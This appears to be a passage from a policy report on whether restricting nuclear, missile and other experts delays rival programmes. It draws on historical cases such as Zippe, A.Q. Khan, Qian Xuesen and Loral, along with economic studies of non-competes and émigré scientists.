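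A lack of design skill therefore probably delayed the test by months at most. American help with reactors, or a supply of American plutonium, could have saved much more time, but the Act blocked that too. The whole cut-off may have delayed the test by a year or two, but nobody can say how much of that delay came from losing access to people and how much from losing access to material.

Britain responded by building the whole industry itself. In 1944 its planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Permanent cooperation with the United States began only in 1958, according to the Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

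### Gernot Zippe and the gas centrifuge

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took German and Austrian scientists to work on its atomic project. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, came from a prisoner-of-war camp in the summer of 1946 and joined a group led by the German physicist Max Steenbeck. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) describes the scientists' work.

The group was building a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder filled with a gas of uranium and fluorine. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 drift towards the wall, which leaves slightly more of the fissile uranium-235 near the middle. Engineers pass the gas through one machine after another until it contains enough uranium-235 for a reactor or a bomb. The hard part is keeping the cylinder from shaking itself to pieces. In March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with a warning that the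 work would end unless the group separated uranium by 1 April. Zippe proposed making the machine as simple as possible, and the simplified machine worked on 21 March.

The Soviet authorities decided when the foreigners could go home. Two German scientists at another laboratory signed two-year contracts in 1946 and went on strike in 1948. One of them, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, was sentenced to 25 years in labour camps. According to a declassified CIA report, the first group of German scientists returned in March 1955, after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. The delay was meant to let their knowledge go out of date. Zippe worked on centrifuges in Leningrad from 1952, spent about two years in a transition camp in Kiev, and left in 1956.

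Zippe's knowledge had lost little of its value. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he found that Western centrifuge research was far behind. The Soviets had not let him take any notes, but Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* quotes him as saying, "I had it in my head". A cooling-off period makes knowledge obsolete only if researchers elsewhere catch up in the meantime. Western researchers had not, so the camp in Kiev delayed the transfer by roughly the two years Zippe spent there.

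The US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe in 1958, according to Time's *Science*, and he rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia. Much of this work seems to have been unclassified, as Restricted Data's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) notes. Washington then asked him to join its secret programme and become an American citizen. He declined and returned to Germany in July 1960 to work for the company Degussa. His final report from Virginia remained public, and *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) says it later helped Iraq's centrifuge team.

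The United States had tried to contain centrifuge technology before Zippe arrived. In 1954 it opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy West German centrifuges, and in 1960 it agreed with its allies to keep centrifuge work secret, according to the National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. But the allies kept developing centrifuges, and in the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their efforts in a company called Urenco.

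Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch subcontractor of the project in 1972. He helped translate German design documents, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan was enriching uranium by 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to countries including Iran and Libya.

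A Dutch rule against Dutch citizens working abroad would not have stopped Khan, a foreigner who was going home. The problem was what his employer let him see, which deemed-export rules are meant to control. Pakistan also needed materials as well as Khan's skill. It had to buy special steel and electronics abroad while Western governments tried to block the sales, and Dennis cites news reports that China gave it enough enriched uranium for two bombs. So the dates of Pakistan's progress do not show how much time Khan's own knowledge saved.

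Iran's experience gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace one missing piece of know-how. The country's centrifuges kept breaking apart, and its engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling them with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance the spinning parts. An experienced builder could have told the technicians to wear gloves. Carrigan estimates that the Iranians lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work finding this out for themselves.

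Restrictions on centrifuge experts also seem to have become less useful over time. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen of the countries acquired centrifuges with very small technical and human resources, and Australia's project began with two engineers. Zippe made a large difference in 1958 because hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew how to build a simple centrifuge. Once his report was public and ordinary engineering had improved, a country no longer needed an expert like him.

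### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists went without regular pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states such as Libya, North Korea or Iran. Russia responded with exit controls. A law of August 1996 lets the state bar people who have had access to its most secret information from travelling abroad for up to five years after they last saw it, and a government commission can extend the ban to ten. Many of the scientists also lived in closed nuclear cities, where the authorities controlled who came and went.

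Western governments paid scientists to stay. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research and paid much of the money directly to individuals. By its own count, the centre supported more than 70,000 scientists and engineers in Russia and neighbouring countries and spent over $800 million. That is roughly $11,000 to $12,000 per person over two decades, including equipment. Most participants worked on their grants part-time and kept their old jobs. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

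The United States also let some scientists immigrate under the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of October 1992, which allowed up to 750 of them, not counting their families, to apply for permanent residence without a job offer. Congress renewed the scheme in 2002 and raised the limit to 950. This was far fewer than the tens of thousands on grants, but the scientists who moved left the market permanently.

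According to Carrigan, the exodus to hostile states never happened, although many scientists emigrated to the West. The grants and the exit rules applied to overlapping groups of people in the same years, so it is impossible to tell from the small number of departures which one worked. Hostile states may also have had little demand for foreign scientists. Carrigan finds that countries building a bomb almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own scientists abroad to train, often under a civilian energy programme, and then bring them home. South Africa did this in the 1950s and 1960s, when five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

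Exit controls do not stop a country from training foreign experts at home. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its own reactor sites, while Western programmes concentrated on Russians who might leave.

Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, did go to Iran, where he reportedly helped with fast-acting detonators. Dennis treats this as an attempt to buy tacit knowledge. Danilenko denied having worked on nuclear weapons. His speciality was making tiny diamonds with explosives, a real civilian industry that draws on the same understanding of shock waves as implosion does. A government that wanted to stop all such experts would also have to restrict people who worked on mining and metals.

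A travel ban costs the government little and applies even to people whom money would not satisfy, but it leaves an unpaid scientist as poor as before and with a strong reason to sell advice from home. Grants reduce that temptation and let foreign sponsors see inside the institutes, much as joint projects between US and Russian weapons laboratories did in the same period. But grants can also help weapons institutes keep their staff, and a scientist can take the money and still consult for someone else. Departure figures cannot show how much difference the grants made, so researchers later surveyed Russian scientists and studied how grants affected them.

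Paying people to stay looks like the better policy for a state too weak to enforce a ban, while a strong state can do both. The absence of new bombs is weak evidence that either policy worked, because the United States was also paying to secure Russia's plutonium and enriched uranium. A country that hired a Russian designer would still have needed one of these materials to build a bomb.

### Part 810 and the prosecution of Allen Ho

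The closest nuclear equivalent of the chip notice is a US Energy Department regulation, 10 CFR part 810. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans need the department's permission to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" (plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they run, so part 810 covers help with civilian reactors as well as weapons. The regulation gives general permission in advance for many friendly countries, but Americans need specific approval for China.

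Part 810 deals with tacit knowledge more directly than the chip notice does, because its definition of assistance includes instruction, skills, training, "working knowledge" and consulting. An American who improves a process in a Chinese chip factory can argue that no listed item has changed hands, but a reactor engineer who gives similar help to a Chinese nuclear company cannot argue this unless the information is already public or comes from fundamental research.

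Szuhsiung Ho, known as Allen Ho, was a Taiwanese-born American engineer with a consulting company in Delaware. According to US prosecutors, from 1997 he recruited American nuclear experts to help China General Nuclear Power, a Chinese state company. The experts advised on a small reactor, fuel assemblies, detectors inside a reactor core, and checking the computer codes that model reactors. Ho did not have the Energy Department's permission. One recruit, a former manager at the federal power company Tennessee Valley Authority, pleaded guilty to his own part 810 offence.

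A grand jury indicted Ho and the Chinese company in April 2016. Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to help produce special nuclear material abroad without permission, and a judge sentenced him that August to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the arrangement had lasted almost nineteen years.

The case shows that a well-funded state company wanted practical advice it could not get from published papers, and that some American experts were willing to sell it. It also shows that a work restriction can go unenforced for a long time. Consulting leaves few customs records, and none of the experts had to move to China permanently. The prosecution may have scared other experts into asking for permission or refusing such work, but one conviction is not enough evidence to tell.

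The case provides almost no evidence about the spread of nuclear weapons, because the charges concerned power reactors and China had already tested its first bomb in 1964 and had its own plutonium and enriched uranium. China also had other sources of expertise on power reactors. The US government had allowed the American company Westinghouse to transfer the design of its AP1000 reactor to a different Chinese state company, and Chinese engineers had been learning from French reactors since the 1980s.

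After Ho's conviction, Washington tightened its policy on nuclear exports to China in October 2018, and BIS put China General Nuclear Power on the Entity List in August 2019. The company connected its first Hualong One, a large Chinese-designed reactor, to the grid in January 2023. Ho's recruits may have saved it some time on fuel or instruments, but the public record does not show how much.

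## Historical cases: rocket engineers

A bomb programme can stall for lack of plutonium, however good its engineers are. Rocket programmes need no single material that is as scarce or as closely guarded, so gaining or losing a few engineers should have a clearer effect on their results. In some cases it did, although weak industry and help from other governments again make that effect harder to isolate.

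### Qian Xuesen's five years in Los Angeles

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US Army sent him to Germany to question the builders of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The Army withdrew his security clearance on 6 June 1950, after the FBI claimed that several of his friends from the 1930s were communists. When Qian prepared to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration agents locked him up for two weeks.

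The government then pursued conflicting aims. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes how the immigration service tried to deport Qian as an undesirable alien while the State Department tried to keep his military knowledge out of communist hands. From April 1951 he could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. He sailed in September 1955, as part of a deal in which China released captured American airmen.

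The delay was supposed to make Qian's knowledge obsolete, and the Defense Department conceded that any secrets he had held were quite possibly out of date and common knowledge in the Soviet bloc. But he was useful to China mainly as a teacher and leader of engineers, and the five-year delay did little to reduce that. He spent part of the time writing *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), a textbook on automatic control, the theory behind missile guidance.

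China had no missile programme for Qian to join in 1950. It was fighting in Korea until 1953 and set up its missile academy, with Qian as the first director, only in 1956. If he had arrived five years earlier, he could have trained students sooner, but he would have spent much of that time waiting for factories, materials and money. His detention probably delayed China's missiles by much less than five years.

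Johnston and colleagues consider Soviet aid far more important to China's missile program than Qian. Moscow trained China's future missile engineers, sent advisers and supplied older missiles to study. China flew its copy of the Soviet R-2 missile in November 1960, a few months after the advisers left. Its first redesigned missile crashed in March 1962, and a corrected version flew in June 1964. Soviet hardware is enough to explain the copy, but Qian's leadership probably mattered more after 1960, when the Chinese had to find their own mistakes.

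In 1999, a committee of the US House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China's intercontinental missiles were based in significant part on American technology that China had obtained illegally in the 1950s. Johnston and colleagues reply that Qian had worked mainly on the V-2, take-off rockets for aircraft and short-range missiles, and that Chinese engineers had to reinvent every component over the next thirty years. They found no confirmed case of Qian passing on restricted information before he left.

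Qian had fought the deportation order and apparently would have preferred to stay, so the United States could most easily have kept him from China by not revoking his clearance. A work restriction like that of October 2022 would not have stopped him from working in China for long, because he was a permanent resident and the rule would have ceased to apply once he had moved there and given up that status.

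### German rocket engineers after 1945

Both superpowers wanted the engineers who had built the V-2. Under a programme called Paperclip, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists of all kinds by 1959, including 127 from the V-2 project. It gave them contracts, let their families join them and later offered citizenship. Many stayed for good, and some of them led the work on the Saturn V Moon rocket.

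The Soviet Union began by hiring Germans in Germany. In July 1945 it opened an institute in Bleicherode, near the underground V-2 factory, with 12 Germans under two Soviet rocket engineers. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist who did not want to leave his family for America, soon joined and ran a much larger group. The Germans recreated drawings, test equipment and whole missiles while Soviet engineers worked alongside them and learned how everything fitted together.

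Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and secret police rounded up more than 2,500 German specialists from many industries, with about 4,000 relatives, and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. Gröttrup led a group of about 170. Many of them lived on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake 300 kilometres north-west of Moscow.

From then on, Soviet engineers set the Germans problems and questioned them about their designs, but did not show them what Soviet factories were building. German specialists helped fix a guidance fault when the Soviet Union first launched V-2s from its own territory in autumn 1947. After that, the Soviet team made little use of them. The authorities took them off secret work and sent them home in batches, so that they would have little recent information to give Western intelligence. Gröttrup reached West Germany in December 1953.

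By then Soviet engineers could manage without the Germans. They had flown their own copy of the V-2 in 1948, and in October 1957 they launched Sputnik, the first satellite, so losing the Germans did not cripple the Soviet programme. The Germans in America launched the first US satellite almost four months later. The race was not a fair test of the two approaches, because the US government had given the first attempt to a different team.

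The effect of any work restriction depends on its timing. Calling the Germans home in 1945 would have hurt the Soviet Union because its engineers were still learning from them every day. By 1950, it would have done almost no harm. Timing also matters in the case of the Americans who left Chinese chip companies in 2022, since many had already worked beside Chinese colleagues for years.

### West German engineers in Egypt

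The Allies had banned military research in occupied Germany, which left its rocket engineers with little work at home. Some went to France. Around 1960 Egypt began hiring others because President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted missiles without depending on the West or the Soviet Union. Wolfgang Pilz, who had worked on French rockets and then at a research institute in Stuttgart, led the design work at a site called Factory 333. In July 1962 Egypt fired four missiles, and Nasser boasted that they could hit any target south of Beirut, which included all of Israel.

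Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, responded that summer with a campaign of letter bombs, abduction and threats. Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the project in Munich, disappeared in September. In November a parcel bomb maimed Pilz's secretary, and another killed five Egyptians at the factory. A gunman shot at and missed Hans Kleinwächter, who was developing guidance equipment in a laboratory in southern Germany. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening the daughter of another engineer. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, who did not want to wreck relations with West Germany, forced out the head of the Mossad that month, and the attacks largely ended.

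Israel also asked the West German government in Bonn to stop its citizens by law. Members of parliament from all the main parties supported a ban on helping foreign states to build weapons of mass destruction, but the government hesitated. The constitution protects the right to choose one's occupation, and the constitutional court had ruled in 1957 that it also protects the freedom to leave the country, within limits set by law. A West German exit ban would also have been embarrassing less than two years after East Germany built the Berlin Wall. Bonn also feared that angry Arab governments would recognise East Germany.

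No such law took effect in the 1960s. Officials and companies instead offered the engineers well-paid jobs at home, where the aerospace industry was growing again. Accounts disagree about when the engineers left. Some have them out of Egypt by the end of 1963, while others have Pilz there until 1965. (Germany did eventually make it a crime for its citizens to help with such weapons abroad, in 1990, after German companies had helped Libya to build a chemical-weapons plant.)

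The job offers and the violence overlapped, so nobody can say which mattered more. An engineer who has read about a parcel bomb is more likely to accept a job in Munich. The programme was also in trouble because its missiles never had a working guidance system and Egypt was paying for a war in Yemen. Guidance was the skill Egypt could least easily replace, so losing a few guidance specialists probably did more damage than losing many welders or engine builders would have.

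Egypt then got its missiles from the Soviet Union, which Nasser had wanted to avoid depending on. It fired three Soviet-made Scuds at Israeli forces on 22 October 1973, killing seven soldiers. Driving out the German engineers may have gained Israel most of a decade, but it did not stop Egypt from getting a working missile.

### The Russian designers at Sheremetyevo airport

Egypt is widely reported to have passed some of its Scuds to North Korea around 1980, and North Korean engineers learned to copy and enlarge them. They later looked to Russia for more advanced designs. According to the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests*, Russian officers stopped more than 60 rocket experts at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport in October 1992, before they could fly to North Korea. The experts came from the Makeyev design centre in the Urals, which built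 submarine missiles and faced budget cuts.

A Washington Post report reprinted by IOL dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and counts family members among the 60. Sixty is a reasonable figure for the whole party, but it may have included far fewer missile designers. Soviet nuclear scientists faced the same poverty in those years, but foreign grants gave many of them a reason to stay.

The same Washington Post report says that US, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that several of the rocket designers had eventually reached North Korea and offered blueprints and advice. The Los Angeles Times found that experts disagreed about how long Russian help lasted. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought the paper trail ended in the early 1990s, but others believed the work had continued.

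The best physical evidence came in June 2016, 24 years after the arrests, when North Korea successfully tested the Hwasong-10. The missile appears to use the engine and many features of the R-27, a submarine missile designed at Makeyev. The public evidence cannot settle whether Russian police kept a valuable design out of North Korean hands for two decades, or whether North Korea got the drawings in the 1990s and took 20 years to turn them into a missile that flew. The second explanation would fit the slow progress of states that received bomb designs.

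North Korea was already developing missiles before the arrests at the airport. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* records a Japanese press report of a failed Nodong missile test in June 1992, months before the arrests. North Korea has since tried to obtain missile technology in ways that do not require experts to travel. The Japan Times (2023) reported that North Korean hackers had spent at least five months of 2022 inside the networks of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a rocket design bureau near Moscow. Investigators could not tell what the hackers had seen or taken.

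### Loral, Hughes and the Long March failures

Between 1992 and 1996, three Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. Hughes built the satellites lost in December 1992 and January 1995. Loral built the third, which was lost on 15 February 1996 when a new type of rocket tipped over at lift-off and hit a hillside near the Xichang launch site 22 seconds later. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates are as high as about 100. After each failure, American engineers helped the Chinese look for the cause.

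Hughes blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch. According to the Cox report's chapter on Hughes, the company put 27 people on the 1992 investigation and met the Chinese on more than 20 days. Its export licence forbade any help that might improve Chinese rockets. Hughes maintained that a Defense Department monitor had approved each disclosure, but the monitor doubted this and the surviving records only partly support it. In 1995 a Commerce Department official approved further advice because he thought the fairing was part of the satellite. It was part of the rocket, and only the State Department could license advice about rockets.

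After the 1992 crash, the Chinese added rivets to the fairing instead of making the structural changes that Hughes wanted. The riveted fairing worked in August 1994, but the next Hughes satellite to fly on one of these rockets, in January 1995, was lost in the same way. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) recounts that China used a fairing based partly on Hughes's advice for two launches late that year. Neither rocket exploded, though a rough ride damaged one of the satellites.

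The 1996 case shows more precisely what experts can add. Insurers had paid out almost $500 million on Chinese launch failures and refused to cover the next launch without an independent review. China invited Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, to chair it. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and several European and American companies. They met the Chinese in California and Beijing in April and early May.

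The Chinese team had traced the crash to a broken wire in the inner frame of the guidance platform, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation. The review committee objected that this did not explain all the data the rocket had sent back before it crashed. According to the Cox report's chapter on Loral, also on GovInfo, the committee named two other possible faults and recommended testing all three. Loral faxed the findings to Beijing on 7 and 10 May without a licence. Around 20 May the Chinese began to test one of the alternatives, a fault in a different frame of the same unit, which they had rejected at the Beijing meeting. By late June they had finished testing and found that the fault was in that frame.

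The report also recommended stricter quality control, tougher vibration tests and backup parts for critical systems. Its advice showed the Chinese where to look and when to distrust an answer, but not how to build a guidance platform. Collins's laser builders learned similar things from one another.

### How help with reliability can improve a missile

The Cox committee concluded that the companies had made Chinese rockets more reliable and that the lessons would be useful for future missiles. US agencies disagreed about how much this mattered. The Defense Department said in 1997 that the advice was likely to improve China's ballistic missiles. The CIA, which looked only at proliferation, had found no significant missile know-how in the Loral report. Officials agreed that Hughes's advice could improve reliability but not range or accuracy.

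Reliability matters a good deal for a small missile force. A hypothetical country with 20 missiles, each with an 80% chance of working, can expect 16 to work. If better testing raises that chance to 95%, it can expect 19 to work. Without the testing, it would need about four more missiles to get the same result.

The parts themselves were poorly suited to missiles. China's missiles at the time had no fairings, and a government review in 1998 found the guidance system an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles, though the Cox committee thought engineers could adapt it. The reviewers worried most about the diagnostic method, because a team that learns to investigate a failed satellite launch properly can investigate a failed missile test the same way. One Chinese engineer who attended both sets of meetings was deputy director of an institute that worked on control devices, and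 the committee suspected he would pass on what he learned to missile designers.

Johnston and colleagues doubt that the Americans made such a difference. They think some junior Chinese engineers were probably already unhappy with the first explanation, and that the review was straightforward engineering. They accept the 1998 reviewers' more modest conclusion that the report may have helped China find the fault sooner. The quick change of direction in May 1996 supports at least this conclusion.

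China's government denied that it had needed help with reliability. In a rebuttal reproduced by FAS (1999), it counted 6 failures in 57 Long March launches, a success rate of 89.5%, compared with 89.1% for the American Titan rockets. After the 1996 failures, however, China reported 28 successful launches in a row by October 2003. If the success rate had still been 89.5%, the chance of such a run would have been only about 4 or 5%. The rockets had probably improved, but not necessarily because of Loral, since China had also tightened its own design reviews and testing, as any launch company would after such a series of crashes.

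The advice also had a safety benefit. A rocket that stays on course is less likely to hit a village, and the review committee told the Chinese that it was "very concerned" about safety around the launch site. Most of the satellites these rockets carried for foreign customers were American-built. Any advice that protected the villagers and the satellites would also have taught Chinese engineers something about why rockets fail. Before allowing such help, a government has to decide whether the safety gain justifies the military gain to the other country, because even careful engineers cannot provide one without the other.

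### The US rule on defense services

The companies had broken a rule that is older and broader than the chip notice of 2022. The State Department's arms regulations require approval for a "defense service", which includes helping or training foreigners to design, make, test, repair or use anything on the US munitions list. That list includes rockets, even those that carry television satellites. eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* gives the definition in force in June 2026. The definition also covers handing over controlled technical data and training foreign forces, according to the University of Washington's *Defense Service*.

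An engineer can break the rule on defense services using only public information. Loral's export manager told the review committee it could freely discuss anything in the public domain, but the State Department said this was wrong. Giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who brings the same article to a technical meeting and uses it to steer the discussion may be providing a defense service.

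Like part 810, the rule therefore covers tacit knowledge much better than the chip notice does. But because the rule is so broad, engineers have trouble knowing when an ordinary conversation counts as a service.

The State Department proposed a new definition in July 2024. It said it had looked for work by U.S. persons that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage but falls outside the current rules (State Department, 2024). The proposal would have added the word "consulting", according to the National Law Review (2024), but the text in force in June 2026 still had the old wording.

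Enforcement was slow. A Defense Department analyst learned of Loral's fax from an article in the trade newspaper *Space News*, and the State Department then ordered both companies to stop. The penalties came years later:

| Company | Year | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2000 | $13 million | Assessing a Long March motor in 1994 |
| Loral | 2002 | $20 million, including $6 million for its own compliance work | The 1996 review |
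| Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business | 2003 | $32 million, including $12 million for compliance work | 123 charges, mainly over the 1995 and 1996 failures |

Loral settled without admitting or denying the charges. It had said in 1998 that its engineers had passed on "no significant technology" and no secrets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Loral arms technology exports lead to $20 million government fine* quotes a statement in which its chairman, Bernard Schwartz, called its staff "patriotic, law-abiding citizens". The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of both Loral and Hughes. Hughes at first denied any unauthorised export, but in 2003 it and Boeing accepted that they should have had licences and that helping a launch operator could aid missile development, according to SpaceDaily's *Boeing and Hughes Electronics Sign Consent Agreement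 With State Dept*. Companies say such things to settle cases, so this is weaker evidence about the missiles than it sounds.

Before the settlements, Congress passed a law in 1998 that put all commercial satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999 and required Americans to get a licence before taking part in a launch-failure investigation. Officials applied the licensing rules to friendly countries as well as China, and to universities. Johnston and colleagues report that Stanford withdrew from an international research project because it would have had to register as a munitions contractor.

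Lamb concludes that the security benefits did not justify the costs. Foreign customers turned to European suppliers, though exchange rates and European subsidies also hurt American companies. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space later marketed satellites without US-controlled parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. Congress allowed most commercial satellites to come off the munitions list again in 2013, but kept the barriers to launching them from China. In the 1996 review, the Chinese had accepted outside criticism of a fatal accident, and the new rules made another such review with American engineers very unlikely.

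### Law, money and force

Governments settled most of these cases by force. The United States held Qian and then traded him, the Soviet Union took the Germans and released them when it no longer needed them, and Russian police stopped the designers at the airport. In Egypt, both violence and job offers led the West Germans to leave. Money could bring them home because West German industry had jobs for them. Russia had nothing comparable to offer its missile designers in 1992, which helps explain why some apparently tried again to leave.

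Only the Loral and Hughes cases centered on a written ban on the work itself, and nobody had emigrated in either case. The engineers gave their advice over a few weeks of meetings and faxes, then went back to their jobs in California. The law could punish their employers and discourage similar reviews, but only after the advice had been given.

Other governments often supplied what the engineers would have brought. Moscow gave China missiles to copy and sold Egypt Scuds, which replaced the rocket project Egypt had run with German engineers. A restriction also lasts only as long as the government imposing it wants to keep it. In September 2023, three decades after Russia had stopped its designers from flying to Pyongyang, President Vladimir Putin met Kim Jong Un at a Russian launch site and indicated that Russia would help North Korea build satellites.

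## Statistical studies and surveys of scientists

In the nuclear and rocket cases, only a few people moved, and so much else changed at the same time that it is hard to say how much their skills contributed. Economists try to address this by following hundreds or thousands of people through a sudden shock and comparing them with similar people it did not affect. They have studied shocks such as a change in employment law, the Nazi dismissals of Jewish scientists and the collapse of the Soviet Union. None of these involved a government stopping its own citizens from working for a rival, so the results apply only in part.

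### Michigan's accidental experiment with non-compete contracts

Michigan had refused to enforce non-compete contracts since 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed that ban as part of an antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found that more than twenty pages of official analysis of the bill did not mention non-competes. A Michigan lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." Because the repeal was unplanned, lawmakers were probably not reacting to a trend in how often inventors changed jobs.

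Researchers analyse such events with a difference-in-differences comparison, subtracting the change in a similar unaffected group from the change in the affected group. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) counted inventors who changed employers and moved to a state that did not enforce non-competes. Before the repeal, 24 of every 10,000 patents by Michigan inventors revealed such a move, and afterwards 32 did. In ten states that still did not enforce non-competes, the figure fell from 20 to 13. Michigan's rate rose by 8 while the others' fell by 7, so the estimated effect is 15 moves per 10,000 patents. The method assumes that without the repeal Michigan's rate would have changed by the same amount as the other states'. Researchers cannot check this directly, but similar trends before the repeal make it more believable.

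The 2008 study used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who were active in Michigan or the ten comparison states before the repeal. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They estimated that the repeal cut job changes by 19.8% among inventors outside the car industry. In *Non-compete Agreements*, Marx and Fleming later gave a figure of 8.1% for Michigan inventors. Job changes in Michigan grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities, who had few employers to choose from outside their own industry.

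Patent records miss any job an inventor held between two patents and do not show who had signed a non-compete, so Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. About a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, often for lower pay. None of them had been sued. They left their field because of what their old employer might do, which Marx and Fleming call a "chilling effect". *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) similarly found that more of Michigan's technical workers switched industries after the repeal, and that those who did earned less.

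This is good evidence of over-compliance, and American chip engineers risk more than a lawsuit. The interviews also suggest that job restrictions can damage professional contacts. One engineer lost touch with many colleagues because people resigned without saying where they were going. Others kept their names out of their new employer's telephone directory so that their old employer would not find them.

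The inventors who left Michigan were disproportionately those with more collaborators and more influential patents. The result held when Marx, Singh and Fleming left out moves to California, and they found no significant effect in Ohio, where the law had not changed. But such moves were rare, with only about 50 in the matched sample of 23,351 patents. In the raw figures, the repeal doubled the risk of leaving relative to the other states, while the full statistical model implies that the risk more than quadrupled. So the repeal probably drove some inventors away, but it is unclear how many.

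A state that restricts its experts may therefore lose some of the best ones if they can escape the restriction by leaving. The October 2022 rule still applies to US citizens who move abroad, but a foreign engineer who might want to work in China one day can decide never to apply for a green card.

### Scientists who lost their colleagues

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, who included university professors. Some departments lost many of their scientists and others lost none. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the research output of these departments, and uses Allied bombing in the Second World War to measure the effect of losing buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. Departments recovered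 from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output in the long run.

The departments' lasting decline does not appear to have happened because the scientists who stayed did worse without their colleagues. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no drop in the productivity of those left behind, even when the people they lost were very eminent. Doctoral students did suffer. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) attributes the decline to the lower quality of the people the departments hired afterwards.

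If a chip company works the same way, the engineers who stay after an American leaves may do their own jobs as well as before, while the trainees learn less and the company struggles to hire anyone as good. That damage would take years to appear in production figures. The comparison has a serious weakness, because a production line stops if nobody can do one of its steps, while a mathematician can still prove theorems after a colleague leaves. Waldinger's results may therefore understate the short-term harm to a fab.

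### Countries that gained experts

Some of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger looked for their effect on American inventions by comparing 60 technical fields in which at least one émigré held a US patent with 106 in which only other German or Austrian chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

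The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom, so the economists repeated the calculation using the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933. Nobody could have chosen a field that early with the American market of the 1940s in mind. The estimate rose to 71%. The economists think the simple comparison gave too low a figure because anti-Semitism kept refugees out of the most promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, turned away the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

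Of 93 dismissed chemists, 26 worked in the United States, and only 13 of them held US patents, 157 in all. Thirteen people could not have produced such an increase by themselves. American inventors already working in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive, but the fields attracted newcomers, most of whom had not previously patented in any of the 166 fields. The émigrés' fields also overlapped with those of younger refugee chemists who had not yet become professors, so the 31% estimate probably captures the effect of a larger migration. The estimate shrinks most when the economists allow for each field's growth before 1933, which is a reason to treat it as uncertain.

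*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30% of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran used a database of 70 years of mathematics papers to compare Americans who worked in Soviet specialities with Americans who did not. Those in Soviet specialities published less after 1992, were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that they had greatly increased the total.

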